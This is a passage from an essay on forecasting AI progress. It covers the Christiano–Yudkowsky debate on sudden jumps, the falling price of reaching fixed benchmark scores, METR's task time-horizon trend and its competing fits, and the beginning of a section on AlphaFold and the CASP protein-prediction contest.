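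Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky claims credit for surprises without forecasting any. He himself predicted that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, would quickly reach a modest value, perhaps under $10 million a year, and then roughly double every year along what he called an experience curve. Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a huge leap within two years would greatly surprise him. This is a fair position for someone who thinks the path is unpredictable, but it makes his view much harder to test.

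In Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), Yudkowsky argued that EfficientZero, a system reported to have learned Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play, was a counterexample to Christiano's view of a heavily funded area.

The survey's cases support parts of both views. Measures of overall performance, which people work hard to raise, jumped less often than measures of single features, as Christiano would expect. The 1919 flight supports Yudkowsky's point that a threshold can turn smooth progress into a sudden effect. But it also fits Christiano's model, because planes had been visibly improving for sixteen years before one could cross the ocean.

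### A base rate for AI

Later in the discussion, Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that base rates from other technologies are nearly useless here. He said that someone in 1800 who heard that new physics would make city-destroying bombs possible could not have estimated their power from the history of ships and buildings. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that a base rate is where one starts before knowing the details. He would start at about 5% for AI and move far from it only if advanced AI turned out to work on some entirely new principle. Shah's approach is reasonable for a forecaster who cannot tell whether such a principle exists, as long as the rate refers to something specific.

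For AI, that means a yearly chance of a jump of a stated size in a measure chosen in advance. The two counts support a starting range of about 0.1% to 1% a year for a very large jump. The survey's own AI records cannot narrow this range because they contain no jump of ten years or more in about 36 years of data, which would be unsurprising even if the true chance were several per cent a year. The range applies to one measure at a time. If 20 independent AI benchmarks each had a 1% yearly chance of a jump, at least one would be expected to jump in about 18% of years.

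The headline shares of 32% and 24% are not the chance that AI will jump in the next few years, because both cover the whole recorded history of a trend or a field. The rate of jumps worth a century of progress also can't be used as the rate of smaller breaks, like the one in sequencing costs. Smaller breaks have to be counted separately, in fast-improving technologies, and measured against the usual yearly deviation from the trend instead of in years of progress.

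Neither count gives the chance that AI's effects on the world will be sudden. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that a steady line on a graph often continues for another year or two. But it argues that nobody knows which height on the line corresponds to which ability. In 1919, by contrast, people knew how far a plane had to fly to cross the Atlantic.

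## The falling price of AI and the problem of units

An experience curve for AI would need a unit that stays the same and a measure of experience. Aircraft makers had both, since one B-17 was much like the next and they could count how many they had built. An AI model released this year can do things that last year's could not, so a change in the cost of "an AI answer" reflects a change in the product as well as in its price. The closest thing to a fixed unit is a fixed score on a fixed set of questions, and a forecaster can track what it costs to reach that score over time.

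### The price of a fixed score

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published this calculation in September 2026. It took five benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and looked for the cheapest way to reach each score at each date. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports that the price has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, a model from OpenAI's o3 family could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent a question.

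Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of AI has fallen four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as computing, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as electricity. These multiples compare logarithmic rates. Lithium batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, so the natural logarithm of their price fell by about 0.14 a year. A 13-fold annual fall in the price of AI lowers the logarithm by 2.56, or about 18 times as much.

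| Technology | Period | Yearly fall in the logarithm of the price | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | 2.56 | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | Two decades from 2001 | about 0.6 | about 45% |
| Computing | About 1940 to 2001 | 0.43 | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 1991 to 2024 | 0.14 | 13% |
| Electricity | The century to 1973 | 0.05 | 5% |

The comparison uses three years of data for AI and decades of data for the other technologies. Roodman and Bye say that coarser evidence extends the same rate back to late 2021, but five years is still a short record. The cost of DNA sequencing fell twentyfold in 2008, a bigger drop than AI's in an average year, but averaging over two decades hides it.

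The 13-fold figure is also an average of quite different rates. Prices fell seven- to tenfold a year on the game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. They fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate for the same score had slowed to 32% a quarter, or less than fivefold a year. If the rate slows evenly in between, the price falls about 350-fold over the two years, whereas extending the early rate would predict a fall of about 5,600-fold.

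Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition removes it. An experience curve would produce the same slowdown in price declines without any premium, because a new product's cumulative output doubles fastest at first. Price data alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) describes individual benchmarks in the study on which costs barely changed for long periods and then dropped suddenly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the cost changed little between 2025 and 2026 before falling sharply in mid-2026. This resembles the simulated designs of McNerney and colleagues, in which one hard-to-improve part kept the total cost high until somebody improved it. Averaging over five benchmarks smooths out these sudden drops.

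### Why the estimates differ

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one, so the researchers multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer. The benchmarks were a mathematics competition, a set of programming tasks and GPQA Diamond. On GPQA Diamond, the price of the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year and the price of the lowest only 1.7-fold, which fits Epoch's finding that new levels of performance get cheaper fastest.

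A low price may also reflect investors' willingness to bear losses more than better technology. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils H. Lehr objected that AI companies sell at a loss, and expected the curve to be much flatter with those losses added back. Subsidies do distort prices, but they make the curve steeper only if they keep growing. If companies had charged the full cost in 2023 and only a tenth of it by 2026, subsidies would account for a factor of ten, while a price falling 13-fold a year would fall about 2,200-fold over those three years.

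Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give better evidence because competition should keep their prices near the cost of the computing. Gundlach and colleagues found that these prices fell only slightly more slowly than those of other models. After allowing for cheaper chips, they attribute about a threefold fall in price each year to better algorithms.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower rate by measuring prices roughly as a statistical agency might. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in natural logarithms), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. At that rate AI becomes 1.7 times cheaper each year, far less than 13 times.

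Most of the gap probably comes from what each study measures. Epoch tracked the cheapest route to a given score, while Zhu's figure covers the whole range of listed models and measures price per token, not per answer. Zhu also tried to estimate the price of completed tasks but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. The data for that estimate covered only 14 of the 87 models that make up Epoch's cheapest routes, so they cannot test Epoch's rate.

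The price of a token is a poor unit because models use very different numbers of tokens for the same task. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) tested eight reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower listed price cost more in total. Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but it cost 38% more to run. Even the same model on the same question used up to 9.7 times as many thinking tokens in one run as in another.

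A fixed score is therefore the better unit for a curve. There is strong evidence that the price of reaching a given score has fallen several-fold a year, but the exact rate depends on the benchmark, the score and how recently a model first reached it.

### What would count as experience

Wright counted aeroplanes, and the nearest equivalent in AI is the number of tokens that companies have served to users. Companies publish only scattered totals, so outsiders cannot draw the curve for the whole industry. A token count would also have the problem that Zou found, since one model may use ten times as many thinking tokens as another on the same question.

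It is also unclear whether serving more tokens makes them cheaper. In the three months with the largest falls in Zhu's index, almost all of the decline came from new models, such as DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025 and GPT-5 nano in September. So a model's price does not fall much as it serves more people, although its running costs may. What engineers learn from serving one model could still make the next one cheaper, just as an aircraft plant's experience makes its next aeroplane cheaper.

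Training is another candidate. Neural scaling laws describe how a model's prediction error falls as a power law in its training data, number of adjustable parameters and computation. The exponents have stayed stable while those inputs grew by five to six orders of magnitude. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) compares an engineer planning a large language model to someone using Wright's curve, "with tokens in place of aircraft".

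Scaling laws have the same mathematical form as Wright's law, but they relate a model's error to the resources used to train that model, while Wright's law relates cost to everything the industry has made before. If a company trains the same model twice, a scaling law predicts the same error both times, and Wright's law predicts that the second run will be cheaper. Prediction error also doesn't measure a model's price or which tasks it can do.

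Spending is the easiest measure to find. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. Epoch AI (2026) reports that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises 2.5-fold.

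Each of these can serve as the horizontal axis of an experience curve. When a quantity grows by a steady factor for long enough, its cumulative total grows by about the same factor. Sahal's identity then converts any pair of growth rates into a learning rate. The table gives the learning rates for three measures of experience and three estimates of the fall in price.

| Measure of experience | Learning rate at 13-fold a year (Epoch) | At fivefold a year (Gundlach and colleagues' lower figure) | At 40% a year (Zhu) |
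|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold, 2.5-fold a year | 86% | 70% | 32% |
| Training costs, 3.5-fold a year | 76% | 59% | 25% |
| Anthropic's compute spending, fourfold a year | 72% | 55% | 23% |

The estimated learning rates run from 23%, close to the rate for solar panels, to 86%, which would mean that each doubling of computing power cuts the price by a factor of seven. A rate that high should be as suspect as the 83% that Lafond and colleagues' method implied for milk. It suggests that much of the fall in price comes from something the chosen measure of experience leaves out, such as better algorithms. The low estimates look more reasonable, but they depend on the same arbitrary choices, and their similarity to the rate for solar panels may be a coincidence.

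### Time and investment

Choosing between calendar time and investment would matter a great deal if investment slowed. The data cannot yet decide it. Suppose that cumulative spending has a yearly growth of 1.39 in its logarithm (fourfold), and that the price at a fixed score falls by 2.56 a year. Write b for the effect of spending and c for the progress that would happen anyway. Then all the data say is

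2.56 = 1.39 × b + c

Cumulative spending could explain all of the fall in price (b = 1.85, c = 0), none of it (b = 0, c = 2.56), or any share in between. These versions fit the past equally well and give the same forecast as long as cumulative spending keeps growing fourfold a year. If that growth slowed to 1.5-fold, the price would fall about twofold a year under the first version and still 13-fold under the second.

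Nordhaus found this problem in ordinary industries, but AI has had no interruption like the Second World War to help separate the two. Epoch AI expects the growth in training costs to continue to 2030, so by the time a forecaster can tell the two apart, the forecast may already have failed.

The organisation METR measures AI capability by how long people take to do the tasks a model can finish. Forecasters disagree about whether to plot its trend against calendar time or against effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Some use effective compute and expect progress to slow when growth in computing slows. In one online exchange, a critic replied that a straight line against calendar time would predict better until AI itself greatly speeds up research.

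The critic's evidence came from computer chips. Up to 2010, progress in chips tracked the industry's yearly revenue and investment poorly, cumulative investment notably better, and calendar time slightly better still. According to the critic, someone in 1990 who predicted chip progress from investment would have forecast badly.

Another participant asked why a moderate cut in investment would not at least bend the trend if a huge cut would break it. The chip data can't settle this, because investment rose over time there too. One suggestion was that some progress has to happen in sequence, so extra money cannot speed it up. The critic also conceded that cumulative investment would probably have given better forecasts than the calendar after 2010, but thought this was because companies invested less once Moore's law was failing, so that slower progress caused the slower spending. The comparison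 was a quick plot of one industry, so it supports little beyond using the calendar for business-as-usual forecasts, as Lafond and colleagues recommend.

### Capability has no natural unit

Prices are measured in dollars, but capability has no comparable unit. The usual substitute, a benchmark score, cannot go above 100%, so progress on a benchmark must slow as scores approach the top, however fast the models are improving. Researchers often correct for this by using the odds of a right answer instead of the percentage. Going from 50% to 75% triples the odds, and going from 97% to 99% roughly triples them too. Treating the two steps as equal makes it easier to fit straight lines, but nobody has shown that they represent the same gain in ability.

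Scores near the bottom of the scale are also hard to extrapolate. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, points out that a straight line through AI's near-zero scores on robotics or remote work might put success decades or centuries away, but benchmark scores have rarely risen in a straight line.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks to avoid the ceiling of any single one, since harder tests can replace those that models have mastered. By Epoch AI's count, its top score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning training. But the size of a point depends on the index's statistical model, which assumes a particular S-shaped relation between an AI model's ability and its benchmark score. Although the index ranks models well, it is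 much harder to say whether 14 points in 2026 is the same amount of progress as 14 points in 2025, and forecasters need to make that comparison to identify a jump.

Zhu showed how much the spacing can matter. Six of the benchmarks that linked older and newer models on Zhu's scale behaved differently for models released in different years, a sign that some models may have seen the questions in training. When Zhu removed the six and estimated the scale again, the ranking of the models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. But with the simplest treatment of errors in the scale, the estimated fall in price dropped by more than half, from 0.89 to 0.38 a year in logarithms.

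### Tasks that have no price yet

The larger difficulty is that a price exists only for something a model can already do. Until a model reaches a given score, there is no price for reaching it, and so no price trend to extrapolate.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted them. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that much of this effect came from how the tasks were scored.

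Suppose an answer is 30 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time, independently of the others, scores about 0.1%. At 90% it scores 4%, and at 99% it scores 74%. Per-token accuracy rises gradually while the score jumps, and a measure that gave partial credit would show the gradual rise.

Later work suggests that some thresholds may be real. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even with scoring that gave partial credit. All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes appropriate. A program with one wrong line may not run, so its user sees a sudden change even if the model's accuracy per token has improved steadily. Forecasting that change from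 accuracy per token requires knowing in advance how much accuracy the task demands.

Erdil argues that extrapolation predicts the pace of progress well for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, and poorly for other tasks. He reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do at the time. The table does not include the abilities that stood out by 2025: answering questions, reading comprehension, programming, mathematics and generating images. A forecaster who extrapolated from the 2016 abilities would have expected better versions of the same abilities.

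For tasks without a record, Erdil proposes starting from the human brain. He estimates that it performs about 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 over a 30-year life. Companies can already afford that much computing, but they lack an equally efficient learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most about 10^45 operations, and people have so far used between 10^26 and 10^30 in their own search. Erdil assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude in between. If the total used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders, which gives a 16% to 20% chance of finding such an algorithm by then. He halves the upper figure to 10% to allow for doubts about the model, then says the true chance should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

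This method has the advantage of giving an answer when a curve cannot. But the answer depends almost entirely on the assumption of equal likelihood, which no hindcast has tested. It also concerns human-level AI in general, not the date of any particular ability.

Once a model can do a task, the price curve quickly becomes useful. Gundlach and colleagues report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle to run one version of o3 on the ARC-AGI visual reasoning test. Suppose a model's first success at a task costs that much and a customer would pay $100. If the price then fell 75-fold a year, the rate Epoch found for newly reached scores, it would drop below $100 in nine or ten months. The task would go from impossible to commercially attractive in under a year, while prices for what AI could already do kept falling at their usual rates.

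## The length of tasks AI can complete

The nonprofit METR devised the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is how long it takes people. Unlike a percentage score, the time horizon has no upper limit. The longest time horizon of any model has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and this growth has become the best-known trend in AI forecasting.

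### How METR measures it

METR's suite had 228 tasks in early 2026, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a computer can score the result. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. The length of each of these tasks is the geometric mean of the professionals' successful times. METR uses estimates for the remaining tasks. Each model attempts every task six times, with software that gives it tools.

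Models usually do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. If β is 0.6 and h is ten hours, the curve gives an 80% chance on one-hour tasks and a 20% chance on 100-hour tasks. The model's 80% time horizon, which METR also publishes, would be one hour.

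The curve averages over very uneven results. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, since models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

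To get a confidence interval, METR randomly resamples the tasks and runs many times and refits the curve each time. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes, or roughly three to twelve hours.

### Seven months or three

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that the length of tasks the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

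In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months, but it dropped from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023 and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024.

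These seemingly small differences become large when a forecaster extends them. The table applies each rate for one year, starting from a horizon of five hours.

| Doubling time | Data | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 2019 to 2025, original tasks | 3.3-fold | 16 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023, revised tasks | 6.9-fold | 35 hours |
| 109 days | Since 2024, original tasks | 10-fold | 51 hours |
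| 89 days | Since 2024, revised tasks | 17-fold | 87 hours |

The choice of slope alone changes the forecast by a factor of five, without allowing for new shocks. The uncertainty is large even within a single row, since METR's interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days, which gives forecasts from 24 to 53 hours.

The online post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, estimates a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. At that rate, a task length of five hours would grow to 54 hours after a year.

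### Forecasts made from the trend

Some early forecasts were too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonable arguments that progress in 2025 could be very fast, perhaps reaching eight-hour horizons by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of just over two hours. Greenblatt estimated that horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 210 days historically, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps.

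The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made the opposite mistake. On 14 January 2026, when the record was about five hours, she forecast the longest horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. She explains on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she raised the figure because the trend might have sped up.

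Within weeks of Cotra's January forecast, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Half of the progress she expected for the year had apparently happened by February. Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative and that she now expected a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. If the uncertainty in her original forecast was symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, she had given less than a 1% chance to a horizon of 100 hours or more.

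Converting Cotra's percentiles into doubling times makes the source of her error clearer. Going from five hours to 24 in a year requires a doubling every 5.3 months, and going to 40 requires one every four months. METR's data since 2024 already implied a doubling every 3.6 months on the original tasks. So Cotra put the recent pace beyond her 80th percentile and gave most of the weight to the older, slower trend.

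That choice was defensible at the time. Between April and November 2025, the record on METR's original tasks rose from 94 minutes, for OpenAI's o3, to 173 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Slightly less than one doubling in seven months looked like a return to the old rate. A month later, METR measured Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes.

METR next updated the measure on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week means 40 hours, this is close to Cotra's January 80th percentile, and her revised guess of over 100 hours was probably too high. The comparison is rough because the update used a new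 set of tasks and "about a working week" is a loose description of an estimate.

### Jump, slope change or noise?

Opus 4.6 was far short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump. The increase in task length from 5.3 hours to 12 is about 1.2 doublings. If task length doubles every seven months, that is eight months of progress, so the model was about six months early. If it doubles every 89 days, the model was four weeks early.

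Some of the rise was probably noise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its lower end matched the best estimate for the previous model. Because the two models took mostly the same tasks, it is clearer that Opus 4.6 was better than how much better it was. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* also pointed out that the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 lay on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. If the model had become much more capable, its 50% and 80% horizons should have risen together, as they had in the past.

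But noise in one measurement does not explain the faster trend. On the revised tasks, the horizon grew from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about 12 hours a year later, doubling every 3.3 months. Halving the last figure to allow for noise still gives a doubling every 4.6 months, much faster than the old rate. Epoch AI's index, which uses different benchmarks, also began rising faster in 2024, and the November update still found horizons doubling every three and a half to four months.

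The way time horizons are measured may account for part of the acceleration. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with 26 models, without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes, but rose almost linearly outside that range. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour, so the trend crossed this range in 2024 and early 2025, and a fit that starts in 2024 will make progress look faster than it was. But horizons also grew quickly in the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, when they were already above this range.

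The best explanation for Cotra's miss is that the trend's slope had begun to change a year or more before her forecast, a change many people attribute to the new reasoning models. Noise made the change look sudden in February. A forecast fitted only to data since 2024 would have been closer, but it would have used far fewer data points and ignored the long record that usually makes a trend trustworthy.

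### An S-curve near its bend

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used METR's data to reach the opposite conclusion in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth is steepest, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. They offered this as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast, and accepted that exponential growth might continue.

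An S-curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The best horizons METR had measured around June 2025, near the fitted inflection point, were between 94 and 109 minutes, so the fitted ceiling must have been about 200 minutes. METR had already estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes in December, though the interval included 200. Opus 4.6 arrived in the same month as the paper, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. METR's revised tasks had raised some recent horizons by up to 55%, but raising the ceiling by that much would bring it to only about five hours, less than half of the estimate for Opus 4.6.

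The choice of error measure explains much of the S-curve's early success. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so every doubling counts equally, while Ge and colleagues minimised the error in minutes. The typical error was 5 minutes for their S-curve and 18 for METR's exponential, but almost all of the error in minutes comes from the few models with long horizons. About five models from 2025 determined the S-curve's three adjustable constants. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison isn't fair, since they and METR fitted their curves to different targets and nobody tested either on new data.

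They also built a second model, in which a horizon is the product of a base model's ability and a boost from reasoning, each with its own S-curve. The base curve's inflection point was in November 2024 and the reasoning curve's was in June 2026. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until July 2026 and then flattened. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a horizon of about six hours in July, but Opus 4.6 had already reached twice that by February. Both curves were too low, and by November there was still no sign of the flattening.

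The theory behind the second model is more persuasive than the fit. Suppose capability is the product of several technologies, each following an S-curve that starts to flatten at a different time. Ge and colleagues prove that the product grows exponentially until the first one flattens, then more and more slowly until the last one does, because each technology stops adding to the growth rate as it matures. Exponential growth can last only if new technologies keep replacing the old ones, so extending METR's line amounts to forecasting that breakthroughs will continue at their past rate.

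METR responds to logistic fits in general by arguing that there is no slowdown in the data, and that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. Fitting a curve to only that part gives very different ceilings after tiny changes in the data. This is a good reason to distrust any particular date for a slowdown, but it doesn't rule one out. The fairly stable drifts in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts offer some reassurance, but those technologies had usually been improving for decades, compared with seven years here.

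### Compute in place of time

Some forecasters plot time horizons against compute instead of date. *METR Time Horizons* cites Whitfill and colleagues, who found that compute had grown three- to fourfold a year and time horizons at about the same rate. The post forecasts that growth in compute will slow after 2030, when further scaling would cost trillions of dollars.

Sahal's identity gives the exponent relating horizon to compute from their growth rates. If compute grows 3.5-fold a year and horizons 3.3-fold, the exponent is 0.95, so doubling compute nearly doubles the horizon. If horizons instead grow 10.8-fold a year, doubling every three and a half months, the exponent is 1.9. The relation between compute and capability changed along with the trend, so a curve fitted to compute before 2024 would have missed the acceleration, just as the trend fitted to time did.

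The two exponents still give different forecasts if compute growth slows. If compute grew only 1.5-fold in a year, a 5-hour horizon would reach about 7 hours with the lower exponent and 11 with the higher one, compared with 16 and 54 hours if compute kept growing at its old pace. A forecast that extends the trend over time would be the same whether or not compute growth slowed.

The post predicted that horizons would return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers. Companies had been using little compute for this training, so they could increase it very quickly until it took up a sizeable share of their total. Two years of fast progress would leave horizons about ten times longer than on the old trend, a gain of roughly two years of ordinary progress. The reported doubling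 time in November was 3.6 months, so the slowdown had probably not come by then.

Others use effective compute, whose growth depends partly on how fast researchers improve algorithms. AI now does some of that work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a METR investigation that found capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. METR measured this with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and judged that AI automation was probably most of the reason the faster pace had lasted.

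Cotra estimates how much help the researchers must be getting. AI capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms, so doubling its pace without extra compute requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' time and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. She raises this to perhaps ten times because ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up.

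Her steps depend on a very simple model, and Anthropic had METR redact most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. If she is right, however, forecasting from effective compute also requires predicting AI's contribution to research, which grows with the capability being forecast. A straight-line forecast on either axis would then be too low by a growing margin.

### Beyond sixteen hours

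When METR published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The suite contains very few tasks that long. Its January revision had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had timed only five of them. Cotra counted 19 software tasks over eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

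Once a model succeeds at more than half of the longest tasks, its 50% point lies beyond all the data and has to be extrapolated from the logistic curve. Suppose the curve passes through a model's success rate on ten tasks of 16 hours each, with β again at 0.6. If the model solves six, its horizon is 31 hours. If it solves seven, its horizon is 66 hours. Solving one more task doubles the horizon, which is equivalent to more than three months of progress at the recent rate.

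The human completion times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for this uncertainty, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number shifts the trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and understate recent growth.

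Long tasks may also differ in kind from short ones. Cotra argues that a team can divide a month's work into parts but can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job. If a project of many months consists of tasks that take a few weeks, a model that can reliably do those tasks might soon manage the whole project, and its time horizon would jump without a comparable gain in ability. METR tries to exclude work that splits trivially, such as a thousand separate one-hour problems, but that line would be harder to draw for a large software project.

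The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models did poorly on the open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions one exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

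*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data from AI companies' own work. A conversion from Epoch's index gave the best models an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure OpenAI found in internal use (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The levels differ partly because the tasks differ. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, while requests inside a company often need background knowledge, and some may be impossible. METR had itself reported that models do worse on messier work.

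Naam's growth figures are a more serious challenge to forecasts that use the METR trend as a guide to AI's practical usefulness. OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated trend did. A forecaster could predict the METR trend correctly and still be badly wrong about how much work companies hand over to AI. However, four months of data from one company is limited evidence, and the 26.7-hour figure is converted from another index.

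## AlphaFold 2 and the reasoning models

The time horizon trend became steeper around when the first reasoning models appeared. Developers trained those models with reinforcement learning, until then best known for teaching computers to play games. Four years earlier, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had also used a method from another field. It predicted the shapes of proteins with a type of neural network that Google researchers had designed for translating text, and it scored far above every other team in the main protein-prediction contest.

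### The protein contest before 2020

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which biologists have long tried to calculate from the order of the amino acids. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) explain in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that the organisers choose proteins whose structures are not yet public and usually give teams three weeks to predict them. The teams therefore make real forecasts, which independent assessors score.

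The main score runs from 0 to 100. AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) describes it as roughly the percentage of amino acids that a model places within a threshold distance of the correct position. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who had entered the contest himself, gives a rough guide in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020): random guesses score about 20, a model with the right overall shape scores about 50, and a model has to get the small details right to pass 90.

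Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* gives the winning median scores for all proteins. CASP's site gives average scores for the hardest proteins, which have no detectable similarity to any known structure.

| Round | Best overall median | Hardest proteins |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 47 | |
| 2002 | About 60 | |
| 2016 | About 60 | 52.9 |
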